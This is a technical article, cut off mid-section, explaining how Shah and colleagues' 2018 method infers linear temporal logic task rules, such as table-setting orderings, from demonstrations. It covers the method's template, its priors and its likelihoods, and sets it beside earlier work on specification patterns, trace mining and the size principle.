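# Bayesian inference of linear temporal logic task rules from demonstrations by Markov chain Monte Carlo

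## Temporal logic, rule mining and learning from examples before 2018

Bayesian specification inference works out the rules of a task from examples of people doing it. It expresses the rules as formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of events, and gives each candidate formula a probability. Ankit Shah, Pritish Kamath, Shen Li and Julie Shah introduced the method at MIT in 2018 and tested it on tasks that included setting a dinner table.

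Someone watching a table being set could learn three kinds of rule. Some things must never happen, such as a hand knocking the centrepiece. Some must eventually happen, such as the fork reaching its place. Others must happen in order. If the dinner plate, the small plate and the bowl are stacked, for example, the dinner plate has to go down first. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, by Shah, Kamath and colleagues, used a table-setting task with all three kinds of rule, with eight pieces to place and a centrepiece to avoid.

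They started from the idea that an apprentice can often tell whether someone has done a job properly long before being able to do it. Most earlier work on learning from demonstration tried to learn either a reward function (a score that the robot tries to maximise) or a policy (a mapping from situations to actions), and it is hard to recover a rule such as "plate before bowl" from either. People can read a formula, so they can check whether it matches the rules they would state themselves or the rules an experimenter gave the demonstrators. They can also check what happens to the formula when one demonstration breaks it.

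### Propositions, traces and temporal operators

Suppose a motion-capture system records the positions of every piece of tableware and the person's wrists, and let x be the record at one moment. A proposition is a yes-or-no fact about the world at one moment, such as "the fork is in its place". A labelling function f turns x into α = f(x), a string of n zeros and ones giving the truth values of n propositions. For the fork, f might check whether it lies within some tolerance of a marked spot. Running f over the whole recording gives a trace, the sequence of truth values that the propositions take during one execution of the task. A demonstration is a trace that a teacher produces and that the learner takes to be acceptable. Shah and colleagues assume that the propositions and the labelling function are known beforehand, so the learner has to learn only the rules.

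Here is a short invented trace for a table with three pieces. "Clear" means that the hands are clear of the centrepiece.

| Step | clear | plate | fork | bowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Amir Pnueli introduced LTL in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. Its formulas combine propositions with the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), and with operators that refer to time:

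- **G p** ("globally", or always) holds if p is true now and at every later step. *G clear*: the hands stay clear of the centrepiece from start to finish.
- **F p** ("finally", or eventually) holds if p is true now or at some later step. *F fork*: the fork gets to its place at some point.
- **X p** ("next") holds if p is true at the following step. *X plate*: one step from now the plate is in place.
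- **p U q** ("until") holds if q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that one. *¬bowl U plate*: the bowl stays off its spot until the plate is in place, and the plate does get there.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first step. The trace above satisfies all four examples.

"Until" requires its second condition to become true eventually, so *¬bowl U plate* is false if neither plate nor bowl ever reaches the table. Weak until, written W, drops this requirement, so *¬bowl W plate* is true if the bowl never arrives. The 2018 paper prints a slightly different definition of U, in which p must still be true at the step where q becomes true. Read literally, that would rule out placing the plate and bowl in the same step, which the standard definition allows. Pnueli's logic also describes executions that may run forever, but table-setting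 demonstrations end, so for them "always" means up to the last recorded step and "eventually" means by that step.

### Bayes' rule over formulas

Let D stand for the demonstrations and φ for a candidate formula. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the formula once the demonstrations are in:

P(φ | D) = P(φ) · P(D | φ) / Σ P(φ′) · P(D | φ′)

where the sum runs over every candidate φ′. The prior, P(φ), is the probability of the formula before anyone has seen a demonstration. The likelihood, P(D | φ), is the probability of seeing these demonstrations if φ were the rule. The result on the left is the posterior. Say there are only two candidates, a loose formula with prior 0.8 and a strict one with prior 0.2, and the demonstrations have probability 0.1 under the loose formula and 0.6 under the strict one. The products are 0.08 and 0.12. Dividing each by their sum, 0.20, gives posteriors of 0.4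 and 0.6, so the strict formula has overtaken the loose one without eliminating it.

The main choices in Bayesian inference of temporal logic rules are which formulas count as candidates and where the likelihood comes from. By 2018 there was useful work on both, but in largely separate literatures.

### The formulas people write

There are infinitely many LTL formulas, and most are of no practical interest. In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett set out to find which ones people use. They wanted to help engineers who check designs with automated tools but find the notation difficult. One of their examples is the rule that a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors there. Writing this rule in LTL takes five nested "until" operators.

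They gathered 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, on subjects from communication protocols to avionics and databases, and sorted them by hand into a small catalogue of patterns. Of the 555, 511 fitted, or 92%. About four fifths applied to the whole run of a system, and the rest only to a stretch of it, such as the time between two events. These were the commonest patterns, with examples moved to the dinner table:

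| Pattern | Table-setting example | LTL form over a whole run | Specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Whenever a glass tips over, someone later rights it | G(P → F Q) | 245 |
| Universality | The hands are always clear of the centrepiece | G P | 119 |
| Absence | No knife ever falls | G ¬P | 85 |
| Existence | The fork gets to its place | F P | 26 |
| Precedence | No bowl without a plate before it | F P → (¬P U (Q ∧ ¬P)) | 26 |

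The 92% is a little generous, because Dwyer and colleagues counted new variants of their patterns as matches, along with some of the roughly ten specifications that were plainly wrong as written but whose intent was clear. They and their associates had also written 304 of the 555 specifications, although the four largest categories came in the same order among outsiders' specifications. Everything they and their associates wrote after the catalogue existed fitted it, so the catalogue probably shapes what people write as well as describing it. It still has a website, *Temporal Specification Patterns*, and other researchers have extended it to particular domains.

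Shah and colleagues took three patterns from the catalogue: universality (something always holds), existence (something eventually gets done) and precedence (one thing comes before another). These make up 171 of the 555 specifications in the 1999 survey, or 31%. Adding absence, which is universality applied to a negated condition, brings the total to 256, or 46%. The selection omits response, by far the most common pattern. That may be reasonable for a task with a beginning and an end, where few things need a reaction every time they occur. The survey's 92% figure applies only to the whole catalogue, not to this smaller selection.

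### Mining formulas from traces

Software engineers already had tools for inferring formulas from traces, a task they call specification mining. It is useful because, as Neider and Roy (2025) note in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, virtually all formal verification requires a specification, and developers seldom write one. The field is large; *A Systematic Literature Review on Mining LTL Specifications* started from a pool of more than 3,000 papers from 2000 to 2024.

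Lemieux, Park and Beschastnikh, in *General LTL Specification Mining* (2015), presented Texada, a miner that takes any LTL formula with blanks, fills the blanks with every combination of events in a log, and returns each completed formula that holds on all the traces. Their running example is a log of four login sessions with four types of event (a login attempt, a guest login, a failed authentication and an authorisation). The template is G(x → X F y), or "x is always followed by y". Of the twelve ways to fill it with two different events, only "a guest login is always followed by an authorisation" holds in all four sessions. Two of the sessions have no guest login, so the formula holds trivially there. Texada can be set to suppress formulas that are supported only by such cases. N events and M blanks give about N^M candidates, so the work grows quickly with the number of blanks.

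By default, Texada discards a formula if a single trace violates it, but users can relax this with a confidence threshold. Confidence is the number of times a rule held divided by the number of times it could have failed, so if two out of three guest logins lead to authorisation, the confidence is two thirds. Lemieux and Beschastnikh, in *Investigating Program Behavior Using the Texada LTL Specifications Miner*, describe these figures as approximate for most templates and advise users to clean a faulty log before mining it. Confidence describes one formula and, unlike a posterior, does not compare it with its rivals.

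In the same paper, Lemieux and Beschastnikh mined 87 traces of a stack, a data structure in which a program "pushes" items on and "pops" them off. They found that a pop came before every push, although one would expect a program to push an item before popping anything. The pattern was true of the log but is useless as a rule about stacks, and it presumably reflects how one program happened to use the code. They concede that telling correct rules from incorrect ones can be difficult, and that wider use may require filtering the output.

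The version of Texada in the 2015 tool paper has an option for several propositions at one time point. Lemieux and Beschastnikh use this option on the dining philosophers, a textbook problem in which five diners share chopsticks, and recover the rule that neighbours never eat at the same time. This version therefore avoids a problem described by Shah and colleagues, who wrote that Texada treats each time step as a single string, so that n propositions become 2^n unrelated events (256 for eight pieces of tableware) and the mined formulas would be hard to interpret. Their objection about uncertainty still holds, because Texada produces a list of formulas with no probabilities over them.

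TempLogIn, from Kong, Jones and Belta's *Temporal Logics for Learning and Detection of Anomalous Behavior* (2017), is closer to the robot's problem because it starts from continuous measurements. It grew out of a 2014 paper by Kong, Jones and other colleagues, *Temporal Logic Inference for Classification and Prediction from Data*. Its formulas are written in signal temporal logic, where a proposition is a threshold on a measured quantity and every "always" or "eventually" has a time window. A typical part of a formula is "The boat's y coordinate stays above 20 for the next 200 minutes."

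TempLogIn searches breadth first, from short formulas to long ones. It begins with single thresholds and tunes their numbers by simulated annealing, a randomised search that gradually becomes less random. It then discards the worst formulas and extends the better ones, adding another piece with "or" if a formula rejects too many good examples and with "and" if it accepts too many bad ones. It minimises the average penalty for misclassified examples, scaled by how badly each one misses, plus a penalty for formula length. In a simulated harbour with 50 normal voyages, 25 that resembled people-smuggling and 25 that resembled preparations for an attack, it found a two-part formula that misclassified 9.5% of the tracks.

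The harbour search needs examples labelled good or bad. Shah and colleagues emphasised this because people who show a robot how to set a table rarely show it how not to. Their description is slightly too strong, since the 2017 paper also has an unlabelled mode. Kong and colleagues tried this mode on 50 simulated train journeys, seven of them with disabled brakes, and it separated the two groups perfectly, although the data still included bad examples. The unlabelled mode also needs an extra "tightness" penalty on formulas that admit too much, because otherwise a formula that every journey satisfies would score very well.

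### What acceptable examples leave open

The difficulty is worse when every example is acceptable. The three-piece trace satisfies seven clauses, or elementary rules in a formula: *G clear*, *F plate*, *F fork*, *F bowl*, and the orderings plate before fork, plate before bowl and fork before bowl. A formula that joins clauses with "and" holds whenever all of them hold, so any selection from the seven also fits the trace. There are 2^7 = 128 selections. Some are equivalent because one clause can imply another (*¬bowl U plate* guarantees *F plate*), which leaves 56 that differ in meaning.

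One of them is the empty selection, the formula with no clauses. Every trace satisfies it, including those in which the person fails at the task.

Further acceptable demonstrations can rule out clauses but cannot establish that any clause is required. If the next person lays the fork first, "plate before fork" is eliminated, leaving six clauses and 64 possible selections. If a third person lays the fork last, "fork before bowl" is eliminated too. The empty formula therefore remains consistent with any number of acceptable demonstrations. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Bayesian specification inference from demonstrations*, name this ambiguity as one of the two main obstacles to their project; the other is the large number of possible formulas.

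A learner could keep every clause that has held in all demonstrations so far, which amounts to joining all of Texada's output with "and". After one demonstration, though, the resulting formula requires all three orderings, two of which may be accidental. Penalizing length, as TempLogIn does, has the opposite problem because, without negative examples, the formula with the lowest penalty is a short one that accepts everything. The learner needs a reason to prefer stricter formulas, and that reason should grow stronger as evidence accumulates.

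### The size principle

Psychologists had studied the same problem in people, who learn words and categories largely from positive examples. Joshua Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (2000) used a number game in which a computer program accepts some of the numbers up to 100. The player sees a few accepted numbers and must judge which others the program would accept.

Suppose the examples are 60, 80 and 10. Both "multiples of ten" and "even numbers" fit. There are 10 multiples of ten up to 100 and 50 even numbers. If the examples are independent random draws from the program's set, each has probability 1/10 under the first hypothesis and 1/50 under the second. The likelihoods of the three examples are therefore (1/10)³ and (1/50)³, a ratio of 5³, or 125 to 1, in favour of "multiples of ten". In general, a hypothesis h with |h| members gives n examples a likelihood of 1/|h|ⁿ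 if it contains them all, and zero otherwise. The size principle follows from this formula. When two hypotheses both fit, the likelihood ratio in favour of the more restrictive one grows with every further example.

The prior still matters. A player who initially thought even numbers were twenty times as likely as multiples of ten would still favour even numbers by 4 to 1 after one example, but would favour multiples of ten by about 6 to 1 after three.

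Tenenbaum compared this with a scoring rule he calls SIM and credits to the psychologist Roger Shepard. SIM ignores the size of a hypothesis, giving it likelihood 1 if it contains all the examples and 0 otherwise. Under SIM, the three numbers do not change the relative probability of "multiples of ten" and "even numbers", and neither would thirty more multiples of ten. A third rule, MIN, picks the smallest hypothesis that fits, much like the learner who keeps every surviving clause. Tenenbaum's eight participants generalised vaguely from one example, but after four examples such as 16, 8, 2 and 64 they nearly all agreed that the rule was powers of two. The full Bayesian model, which applies the size principle and then averages over hypotheses, matched their ratings with an R² of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.74 for SIM and 0.47 for MIN. Eight people is a small sample, but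 the full model also ranked first in a word-learning experiment, with 0.98 against 0.83 for SIM and 0.76 for MIN.

The size principle extends easily from numbers to formulas. In an earlier paper, Tenenbaum had applied it to rectangles, where a concept is a set of intervals that must all hold at once, much as a formula is a set of clauses. The members of a formula are the traces that satisfy it. For example, eight pieces of tableware can be placed one at a time in 40,320 orders. If the dinner plate must precede the small plate and the small plate must precede the bowl, a sixth of those orders remain, or 6,720. Each demonstration that follows this rule then favours it by 6 to 1 over no rule, and three such demonstrations favour it by 216 to 1.

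All of this assumes that examples are drawn at random from whatever the true rule allows. Tenenbaum's experiment was designed to satisfy this assumption, but people setting tables do not choose at random among the 6,720 permitted orders. Someone who always begins with the fork out of habit produces traces that all satisfy "fork first", a condition that only one in eight of the permitted orders meets. Three such demonstrations would count as 512-to-1 evidence for "fork first", even though nobody holds it as a rule. SIM would not make this mistake, but it would also fail to learn the stacking rule from those demonstrations.

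Both rules also give a hypothesis zero likelihood if a single example falls outside it, so one mistake by a demonstrator would permanently rule out the true formula. Shah and colleagues adapted both rules in 2018. They allowed a small probability for a demonstration that violates the formula, and in their version of the size principle they counted clauses instead of permitted traces.

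## 2018: the formula template and the priors over it

Every candidate formula in Bayesian specification inference has the same overall form. It joins three parts with "and":

φ = φ_global ∧ φ_eventual ∧ φ_order

The template is a fixed form whose parts correspond to the three patterns from Dwyer's catalogue: conditions that always hold, subtasks that eventually get done, and subtasks that come in a certain order. Shah explains on the method's project page, *Bayesian Specification Inference*, that restricting formulas to this template keeps their number manageable and builds useful assumptions into the learner.

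### The three parts

For the "always" part, someone first writes a list T of conditions that might have to hold throughout. The learner's job is to find the right subset τ of that list. The formula is then

φ_global = ⋀ G t, for every t in τ

where the large ∧ means "join all of these with 'and'". The dinner-table list has one member, *clear*, which is true when both of the person's wrists are outside a region around the centrepiece. Each proposition on the list has to be true when things are going well, since G requires it to stay true. The 2018 paper defines the threats in its simulated task the other way round, as true inside the danger zone, and Shah and colleagues put this right in the 2023 journal version.

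The "eventually" part starts from a list Ω of subtasks, such as placing the fork. Each subtask w has a proposition ω_w that is true when the subtask is complete, and a condition proposition π_w that is true when the situation calls for it. The learner looks for the subset W₁ of subtasks that people have to complete whenever their conditions hold:

φ_eventual = ⋀ (π_w → F ω_w), for every w in W₁

An implication with a false left-hand side is true, so the clause imposes no requirement when π_w is false. No temporal operator precedes π_w, so only its value at the first step matters. Shah and colleagues give the example of a dessert spoon, which has to be on the table only if the menu includes dessert. One formula can therefore cover several menus. In the table-setting task, the experimenters fixed the values of π before each demonstration and kept them constant throughout.

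The ordering part comes from a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which arrows connect subtasks and no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. An arrow from the dinner plate to the small plate means that the dinner plate goes first. If a path of one or more arrows leads from w₁ to w₂, then w₂ is a descendant of w₁, and the formula gets a clause for the pair even if no single arrow joins them. With W₂ as the set of all such pairs,

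φ_order = ⋀ (π_w₁ → (¬ω_w₂ U ω_w₁)), for every (w₁, w₂) in W₂

A chain of k subtasks has k − 1 arrows but yields k(k − 1)/2 clauses. Three stacked pieces give 3 clauses, and eight pieces in a single fixed sequence give 28.

The clauses for distant pairs matter when an object between them in the order is not needed. Placing the dinner plate before the small plate, and the small plate before the bowl, already ensures that the dinner plate comes before the bowl. But if the meal needs no small plate, its condition proposition is false and the clause "small plate before bowl" no longer applies. Only the separate clause "dinner plate before bowl" then prevents the bowl from being placed first.

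### The table-setting rule in full

The eight pieces are the three that sometimes form a stack (dinner plate, appetiser plate and bowl), three items of cutlery (knife, fork and spoon), a mug and a water glass. With *plate* for the dinner plate and *small* for the appetiser plate, the rule that the demonstrators had to follow is the conjunction of these clauses:

| Part | Clauses | Number |
|---|---|---|
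| Always | G clear | 1 |
| Eventually | π_plate → F plate; π_small → F small; π_bowl → F bowl; π_fork → F fork; π_knife → F knife; π_spoon → F spoon; π_glass → F glass; π_mug → F mug | 8 |
| Ordering | π_plate → (¬small U plate); π_plate → (¬bowl U plate); π_small → (¬bowl U small) | 3 |

That makes 12 clauses. The longest formula the template allows for this task has 37, with all 28 orderings in place of the three.

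Deleting two of the twelve clauses, *π_plate → F plate* and *π_small → F small*, would leave a formula that accepts exactly the same traces, because an "until" clause already guarantees that its second condition eventually holds. The learner still treats the 12-clause and 10-clause versions as different candidates, and the difference matters because the 2018 scoring rule counts clauses.

### Coin flips for "always" and "eventually"

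Shah and colleagues define the prior by means of a probabilistic program, which is a program that makes random choices as it runs. The prior probability of a formula is the probability that the program produces it. The program builds the three parts independently, so, as Shah and colleagues put it on their conference poster, the prior is a product:

P(φ) = P(φ_global) · P(φ_eventual) · P(φ_order)

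For the first two factors, the program flips a coin for each condition in T and each subtask in Ω, and the coin comes up "include" with probability 0.8. The dinner table needs nine flips, one for the centrepiece and eight for the pieces. All nine come up "include" with probability 0.8⁹ (about 0.13) and "leave out" with probability 0.2⁹ (about one in two million).

This setting partly solves the problem of the empty formula, which fits any set of demonstrations. A fair coin would give the complete set and the empty set the same probability, 1/512 each. The 0.8 coin favours the complete set by 4⁹, or about 262,000, to 1 before any demonstrations are seen. It also happens to suit the task, because all nine candidates on the dinner-table lists belong to the true rule. The learner never has to reject a false "always" or "eventually" candidate there, so it mainly has to discover the ordering.

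Because the program draws ordering clauses independently of "eventually" clauses, it may leave out "eventually fork" but still draw "fork before spoon", which makes the fork required anyway.

### Three ways to draw an ordering

Shah and colleagues offer three programs for the ordering part, each of which produces only certain shapes of graph. They reason that a well-chosen restriction lets the learner use fewer demonstrations.

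**One linear chain (prior 1).** The program shuffles the subtasks and requires them in the resulting order. With eight pieces, all 40,320 orders are equally likely. The dinner-table rule leaves five pieces free, so this prior gives it zero probability, and its posterior probability stays zero however many demonstrations are observed.

**Sets of linear chains (prior 2).** The program again shuffles the subtasks, then splits the sequence into chains. After each subtask, it starts a new chain with probability 0.3; otherwise, it adds the next subtask to the current chain. Subtasks are ordered within a chain but not across chains.

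Suppose the shuffle is fork, dinner plate, small plate, bowl, mug, knife, spoon, glass. To get the true ordering, the program has to break after the fork, continue twice so that the plates and bowl form one chain, and then break at each of the remaining four gaps. This sequence of five breaks and two continuations has probability 0.3⁵ × 0.7², or about 0.0012. The same is true of any shuffle that keeps the three stacked pieces together in the right order, and 720 of the 40,320 shuffles do, or one in 56. The true ordering has a prior probability of about one in 47,000.

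**Prior 3** makes the graph a forest, which is a collection of trees. Each subtask must come before everything below it in its tree, while subtasks on separate branches may come in any order. The program shuffles the subtasks and inserts them one at a time. A new subtask joins an existing tree with probability proportional to the number of subtasks already in it, or starts a new tree with probability proportional to a constant, N_new, which Shah and colleagues set to 5. If it joins a tree, the program places it below the root by repeating the same choice among the branches there.

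The rule resembles the Chinese restaurant process, a standard construction in statistics. Customers enter a restaurant one by one. Each sits at an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people already there, or at an empty table with probability proportional to a constant, so big tables tend to get bigger.

For example, if the insertion order is dinner plate, fork, small plate, bowl, the dinner plate starts the first tree. The fork goes under it with probability 1/6 and starts its own tree with probability 5/6. If the fork starts its own tree, the small plate goes under the dinner plate with probability 1/7. If that happens, the trees have sizes 2 and 1, so the bowl joins the dinner plate's tree with probability 2/(2 + 1 + 5), or 1/4. Once in that tree, the bowl goes beneath its one branch, the small plate, with probability 1/6 or beside it with probability 5/6. Given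 the earlier placements, the bowl therefore ends up below the small plate with probability 1/4 × 1/6, or 1/24.

Over all shuffles and insertions, the true dinner-table ordering has a prior probability of about one in 23,000 under the forest program, roughly double its probability under sets of chains. Having no ordering at all is about 10 times as probable as the true ordering under sets of chains and 450 times as probable under forests, so the forest prior requires stronger evidence from the demonstrations to favor the true ordering.

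### How many formulas there are

The nine coin flips allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations of "always" and "eventually" clauses. Each can go with any ordering graph, so the number of candidate formulas is 512 times the number of graphs.

A set of chains divides labelled items into ordered lists. *Number of "sets of lists"*, in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), gives 394,353 such sets for eight items. Adding a node above all the roots of a forest turns it into a single tree, so Arthur Cayley's formula gives (n + 1)^(n−1) forests on n items, as OEIS records, or 9⁷ = 4,782,969 for eight. The last row of the table below covers every consistent ordering that a directed acyclic graph can express, with counts from OEIS's *Number of partially ordered sets ("posets") with n labeled elements*.

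| Shapes allowed | Orderings of 3 pieces | Orderings of 8 pieces | Formulas for the dinner table |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 6 | 40,320 | 2.1 × 10⁷ |
| Sets of chains | 13 | 394,353 | 2.0 × 10⁸ |
| Forests | 16 | 4,782,969 | 2.4 × 10⁹ |
| Any acyclic graph | 19 | 431,723,379 | 2.2 × 10¹¹ |

The three-piece column shows what each restriction excludes. Forests include three orderings that sets of chains lack, in which one piece comes before the other two and those two can go in either order. Both exclude the three orderings in which one piece has to wait for two others that can go in either order. All three priors therefore exclude a rule such as "put the bowl down only after both the plate and the napkin, in either order". With eight pieces, forests cover about 1% of all possible orderings and sets of chains about 0.1%.

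These totals count sets of clauses, and the number of distinct meanings is smaller because some clauses are redundant, like the two in the dinner-table rule. The totals still rise steeply, to about 10¹⁴ formulas for twelve subtasks and one constraint under sets of chains. One of the NeurIPS reviewers of Shah and colleagues doubted that the method would scale to the quest games and multi-stage robot tasks that motivated it. That doubt was fair, since the paper tested nothing larger than the eight-piece table. The reviewer also objected that the method has to check every formula of one length before moving on to longer ones, which better describes TempLogIn's breadth-first search. Shah and colleagues' method draws whole formulas of any length at random.

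### Two subtasks, and a claim that does not add up

With only two subtasks, say fork and spoon, the priors are small enough to work out by hand.

Under the sets-of-chains prior, the program shuffles the two subtasks and then continues the chain with probability 0.7. The shuffle makes both orders equally likely, so "fork before spoon" and "spoon before fork" each have probability 0.35, and "no order" has the remaining 0.30. Under the forests prior, the first subtask starts a tree of size 1 and the second goes beneath it with probability 1/(1 + 5) = 1/6, so each order has probability 1/12.

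| Prior | Fork before spoon | No order | Spoon before fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Sets of chains | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Forest | 1/12 ≈ 0.08 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 | 1/12 ≈ 0.08 |

Shah and colleagues write, and repeat in 2023, that the forest prior gives longer chains of subtasks a higher probability than the sets-of-chains prior does. The published settings give the opposite result. For two subtasks, the forest prior would favour an ordering more strongly than the sets-of-chains prior does only if N_new were below about 0.43, and the paper sets it to 5.

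The gap widens with eight pieces, where formulas drawn under sets of chains have 11.3 ordering clauses on average, compared with 3.2 under forests. The program for sets of chains puts all eight pieces into a single sequence about once in 12 draws, while the forest program does so about once in 82 trillion.

These results are calculated from the printed pseudocode and settings, and the code that Shah and colleagues ran may differ. The pseudocode is the same in the 2018 paper and the 2021 preprint, so a typesetting error in the first version is not an obvious explanation. A mix-up over the 0.3 would explain only a little. If the code used it as the probability of continuing a chain, the average for eight pieces would drop to 2.8 clauses, just under the forest's 3.2. But with two subtasks, sets of chains would still favour an ordering more than forests do.

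The claim may also reflect the results after inference, since the forest prior did tend to return surplus orderings in the experiments. That could happen without any initial preference for long chains. If every demonstrator happens to start with the dinner plate, a forest can represent "dinner plate first" as seven ordering clauses and leave the other pieces free. A set of chains cannot do this without also putting those seven pieces in a fixed order, which the demonstrations would probably contradict. Forests have more ways to add orderings that fit the data, and a scoring rule that rewards extra clauses would then favour them.

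### One prior in place of three

The user has to choose one of the three programs before seeing the results, and a poor choice can exclude the true rule. Another NeurIPS reviewer of Shah and colleagues' paper suggested merging the programs. The combined program would pick one of the three with equal probability, then draw an ordering from it. In the fork-and-spoon case, this gives nearly equal probabilities of 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31.

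The merged prior would give a positive probability to everything that any of the three priors can produce, and the demonstrations would then help determine which shape of graph fits best. The loss in probability is modest, because every ordering would keep at least a third of the highest probability that any of the three gives it. But with a single chain among the options, a third of the prior would go to formulas that fix the position of every piece, which few household tasks require. Shah and colleagues kept the priors separate in the 2023 article, which let them compare the three but left the choice to the user.

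### What the template leaves out

In his doctoral thesis, *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks*, Shah (2021) calls the template an "expressive but relevant fragment of LTL". "Relevant" is easier to defend than "expressive", because conjunctions of "always", "eventually" and "before" describe a good deal of assembly and household work, but several ordinary kinds of rule do not fit the template.

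The template cannot join rules with "or". For example, a host might want either a mug or a water glass at each place. LTL can express this rule as *F mug ∨ F glass*, but the template cannot. The closest formulas it allows require both items, one particular item, or neither.

The template also has no rules for repeated responses, such as "whenever a glass tips over, someone rights it." The condition propositions cannot express these rules because they apply only to the first step. The "eventually" clause *F fork* requires the fork to reach its place but not to stay there, so a fork that later ends up on the floor still satisfies it.

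The template also cannot express deadlines. It can require the bowl to follow the plate, but not to follow it within a minute. The time windows in TempLogIn's formulas can express such limits.

A user can work around some of these gaps by defining more complex propositions. If one proposition is true whenever a mug or a glass is in place, a plain "eventually" clause covers the choice between them. If the recorded state includes a clock, "always, either less than a minute has passed or the fork is in place" becomes an ordinary "always" clause. But someone has to think of the rule beforehand and build it into the labelling function, so the learner only has to confirm it.

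Shah and colleagues assume that the user supplies the propositions, the labelling function, the lists T and Ω, and the condition for each subtask. For the dinner table, this meant specifying how far each piece's position and rotation could deviate from the target and still count as correct, and how close a wrist could come to the centrepiece. If a tolerance is too tight, a fork that any person would accept never counts as placed, and a good demonstration looks like a violation. The method cannot learn a rule about something absent from the lists, such as keeping sleeves out of the soup, even if every demonstrator follows it, because no formula represents that rule.

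## 2018: how a demonstration scores a candidate formula

Under the sets-of-chains prior, the true dinner-table ordering starts with a probability of about one in 47,000, so the demonstrations must provide most of the evidence for it, through the likelihood P(D | φ). An exact likelihood would need a model of how often someone with no rule in mind would happen to put the dinner plate down before the bowl, and how often someone who knows the rule would slip. Shah and colleagues had no such model, so they used a substitute that depends only on the formula and on whether the demonstration satisfies it.

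### One pattern out of 2^N

Each clause of a formula is either true or false on a given trace, so a formula with N clauses has 2^N possible patterns of truth values. The formula holds only in the pattern where every clause is true. Shah and colleagues give all the patterns the same probability, following Laplace's classical interpretation, in which an event's probability is its share of a set of equally likely outcomes. They then weight each formula that a demonstration satisfies in proportion to 2^N, a rule they call the complexity-based likelihood.

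It may seem odd that a pattern with probability 1/2^N should earn a weight of 2^N. The paper leaves out the step in between, which is the reasoning behind the size principle. Someone who ignores the rule satisfies it by luck once in 2^N tries. Someone who follows the rule produces only traces that satisfy it, so all of the probability falls on that small share of traces, and each of them becomes 2^N times as likely as before. If P₀(α) is the probability that a person with no rule in mind produces the trace α, then

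P(α | φ) = P₀(α) × 2^N, when α satisfies φ.

The twelve-clause rule for the dinner table therefore earns 4,096 for each demonstration that satisfies it, and the empty formula earns 1.

### Why ratios are enough

A weight of 4,096 is not a probability, and nobody knows P₀(α). Neither matters, because P₀(α) is the same for every candidate formula. It multiplies every term above and below the line in Bayes' rule, and so it cancels. Shah and colleagues accordingly define the likelihood only as a ratio between two formulas, the first of which the demonstration satisfies:

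- P(α | φ₁) / P(α | φ₂) = 2^N₁ / 2^N₂, if α also satisfies φ₂
- P(α | φ₁) / P(α | φ₂) = 2^N₁ / ε, if α violates φ₂

Here ε is the violation penalty, which sets how much a formula's score drops when a demonstration violates it. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that Shah and colleagues' paper never shows how this ratio enters Bayes' theorem, which might confuse readers from outside Bayesian machine learning. The learner multiplies each formula's prior probability by one weight per demonstration (2^N or ε), then divides by the sum of these products over all formulas.

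The weights multiply because Shah and colleagues treat the demonstrations as independent. Their 2023 article puts the prior P(φ) inside the product, which would count the prior again for every demonstration. This is probably a slip, since the article's worked example leaves the prior out.

The second scoring rule is the complexity-independent likelihood, adapted from the SIM model that Tenenbaum tested. A demonstration has likelihood 1 − ε under any formula it satisfies and ε under any formula it violates, however many clauses the formula has.

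### Two subtasks, always in the same order

Suppose a place setting is known to need both a fork and a spoon, and every demonstrator puts the fork down first. Three formulas remain. Under the sets-of-chains prior, "fork before spoon" and "spoon before fork" each have probability 0.35, and "no order" has probability 0.30.

The formula with no order has two clauses, *F fork* and *F spoon*, so each demonstration gives it a weight of 4. "Fork before spoon" adds a third clause and has a weight of 8. Every demonstration violates "spoon before fork", and its weight is small enough to ignore here. After one demonstration, multiplying each prior by its weight gives 0.35 × 8 = 2.8 for "fork before spoon" and 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 for the formula with no order. The posterior probability of "fork before spoon" is therefore 2.8/4.0, or 0.70. Each further demonstration doubles its odds.

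| Fork-first demonstrations | "Fork before spoon", complexity-based | "Fork before spoon", complexity-independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.54 |

Under the complexity-independent rule, the first demonstration rules out "spoon before fork" and redistributes its probability to the other two formulas in proportion to their priors. Further demonstrations that place the fork first leave the probabilities unchanged.

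The ordering column would be the same if the learner also had to infer which pieces are required, because the prior and the weights both split into a part for the "eventually" clauses and a part for the ordering. Under the complexity-based rule, the probability that both pieces are required would rise from 0.64 to 0.79 after one demonstration and 0.98 after five. Under the complexity-independent rule, it would stay at 0.64, and the probability that neither is required would stay at 0.04, however many demonstrations the learner saw.

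The 2-to-1 credit per demonstration is correct if people without a rule are equally likely to choose either order, but they may not be. Five right-handed people who all reach for the fork first out of habit produce the same traces as five people obeying a rule, so the learner assigns the rule the same probability of 0.97. If someone without a rule would still start with the fork nine times in ten, each demonstration should favour the rule by only 1 to 0.9, and five of them should bring its probability to 0.66. If they would always start with the fork, the demonstrations carry no information about the rule, and the complexity-independent answer of 0.54 is correct.

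Shah and colleagues expected larger sets of demonstrations to correct such mistakes, because a larger set is more likely to include a demonstration that breaks a false rule. That depends on the demonstrators varying what they do. Sobti, Shome and Kavraki, who reused this likelihood in *Efficient Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Human Demonstrations using Experiment Design* (2023), note that non-experts may not naturally vary their demonstrations when the situation stays the same. In their example of a pie recipe, the learner has to see flour and apples added in both orders to find out that either order is allowed.

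### The violation penalty

The published setting for ε is

ε = 4 × log 2 × (|T| + |Ω| + ½|Ω|(|Ω| − 1))

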